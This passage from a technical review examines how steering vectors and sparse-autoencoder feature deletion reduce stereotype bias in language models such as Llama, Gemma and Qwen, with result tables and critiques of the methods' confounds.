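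Because the prompts are matched, the two sets don't differ in sentence form, but the vector could still affect how much the model generalises. Telling a model to be prejudiced may make it more likely to write sweeping claims, and the vector could capture that tendency. The vector could also capture a tendency not to answer. In Siddique and colleagues' example, steering changes an answer from a named driver to "Can't answer", which is correct for that question. They don't report separate results for questions where the story does identify the person, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from declining more often.

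Other studies alter features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of building a vector from contrasting examples. In early work of this kind, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) strengthened and weakened features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate changes shifted BBQ scores with little loss of general ability, but some features also affected kinds of bias unrelated to their labels. BBQ's multiple-choice answers can't show whether the model generalised less.

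*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether deleting features could remove stereotypes from a Gemma model without damaging its ability to recognise demographic groups. The model labelled each item in lists of eight names or professions, for example by race. The study measured bias by how far the labels for professions departed from an even split for race and gender, and from official US statistics for education.

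They chose features in two ways: by their estimated effect on the answer, and by their correlation with a demographic label.

| Features deleted | Change in bias about professions |
|---|---|
| Gender, chosen by effect | −6.1% |
| Race, chosen by effect | −34.2% |
| Education, chosen by effect | +75.5% |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% |

Accuracy at matching names to groups rose by 0.8 per cent in the gender experiment and fell by 2.1 per cent in the race experiment. The education result went wrong because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" almost every time, including for every teacher. The success with race was uneven, since bias fell sharply for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

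The prompts are word lists in a fixed format and contain no generic sentences, so generic form can't confound the choice of features, though other aspects of the wording might. The most influential features responded to formal, technical and academic language, not to explicit mentions of a group. Shan and Mueller interpret this as a sign that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence. But some of these features may just help the model handle a formal labelling task, in which case deleting them would disturb its answers in general. The collapse towards one degree is at least consistent with this.

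### Tracing stereotypes from activations to answers

Tumurchuluun and colleagues go furthest in comparing where a model represents stereotypes with what changes its output. Their probes worked best at an earlier layer than the last one, where the estimated influence peaked. The gap between the two layers was 36 per cent of the model's depth in Qwen, 48 per cent in Gemma and 53 per cent in Llama.

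They estimated influence by attribution patching. This method takes two versions of an input, such as a story with and without the evidence that settles the question, and approximates what would happen if one layer's activation in the first run replaced that in the second:

influence ≈ (gradient of the answer margin) · (a₁ − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. The answer margin is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong option, and the gradient measures how sensitive the margin is to small changes in a₂. In Llama, the average influence was 0.394 at the last layer and 0.237 across all layers.

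This result means that a probe's accuracy is a poor basis for choosing where to steer, so the builder should test several layers by their effect on the text. It doesn't mean that people should steer at the last layer. A peak there isn't surprising, because that layer feeds directly into the output, and many other properties might show the same pattern.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features. In BBQ-style stories that leave the answer open, they compared activations at the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the other person ("grandson"). Neither answer is correct, so the comparison avoids the conflict with the evidence, which could have helped their probes. Sentence form is also nearly constant, since only the answer changes. But the two answers name different people, so a feature could be responding to old age and not to a stereotype about it. Descriptions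 of 139 of the Llama features suggest that many do something like this. The descriptions include pronouns, family roles, body weight and mental illness, and 123 of them match the category under study.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed the features one at a time and measured bias on SHADES, a separate multilingual benchmark of stereotypes. They used four sets of features, two of them from the same Llama model.

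| Set of features | Features tested | Mean change in bias | Significant reductions | Similar effect across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 535 | −0.0553 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma, English | 744 | −0.0156 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen, multilingual | 702 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |
| Llama, multilingual | 499 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |

The effects were small on average and went in both directions. If the tests were two-sided at the 5 per cent level, about 2.5 per cent of them would show a significant reduction by chance, so only the first set is clearly above chance. Even in that set, removing features linked to disability raised bias by an average of 0.280, whereas in Gemma it lowered bias by 0.090.

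The large effects in the first set may also come from reconstruction error. Removing a feature means rebuilding the activation from the remaining features, which loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The English Llama autoencoder uses only 50 features at a time, far fewer than the others, so it may lose more. A control that rebuilds the activation without removing any feature would separate the effect of this loss from the effect of removing the feature.

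No feature in any of the four sets had a similar effect across social categories. The researchers judged similarity by dividing the standard deviation of a feature's effects by their average absolute size, with 0.5 as the cut-off. For example, changes of −0.10, −0.12 and −0.08 give a ratio of 0.16, which counts as similar, while −0.10, +0.10 and −0.10 give 0.94, which does not. Random error raises the ratio when effects are small, so some features may have failed because the measurements were noisy.

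This is relevant to the search for a single stereotype direction. We might expect a feature that weakened generalisations of every kind to lower bias in several categories at once, but none of the features did so consistently. However, the researchers selected features by comparing two answers with nearly the same form, so any effect of genericity would cancel out. They would probably not have selected a feature for genericity, so the study can't rule out that one exists or that a vector built from less carefully matched examples would contain it.
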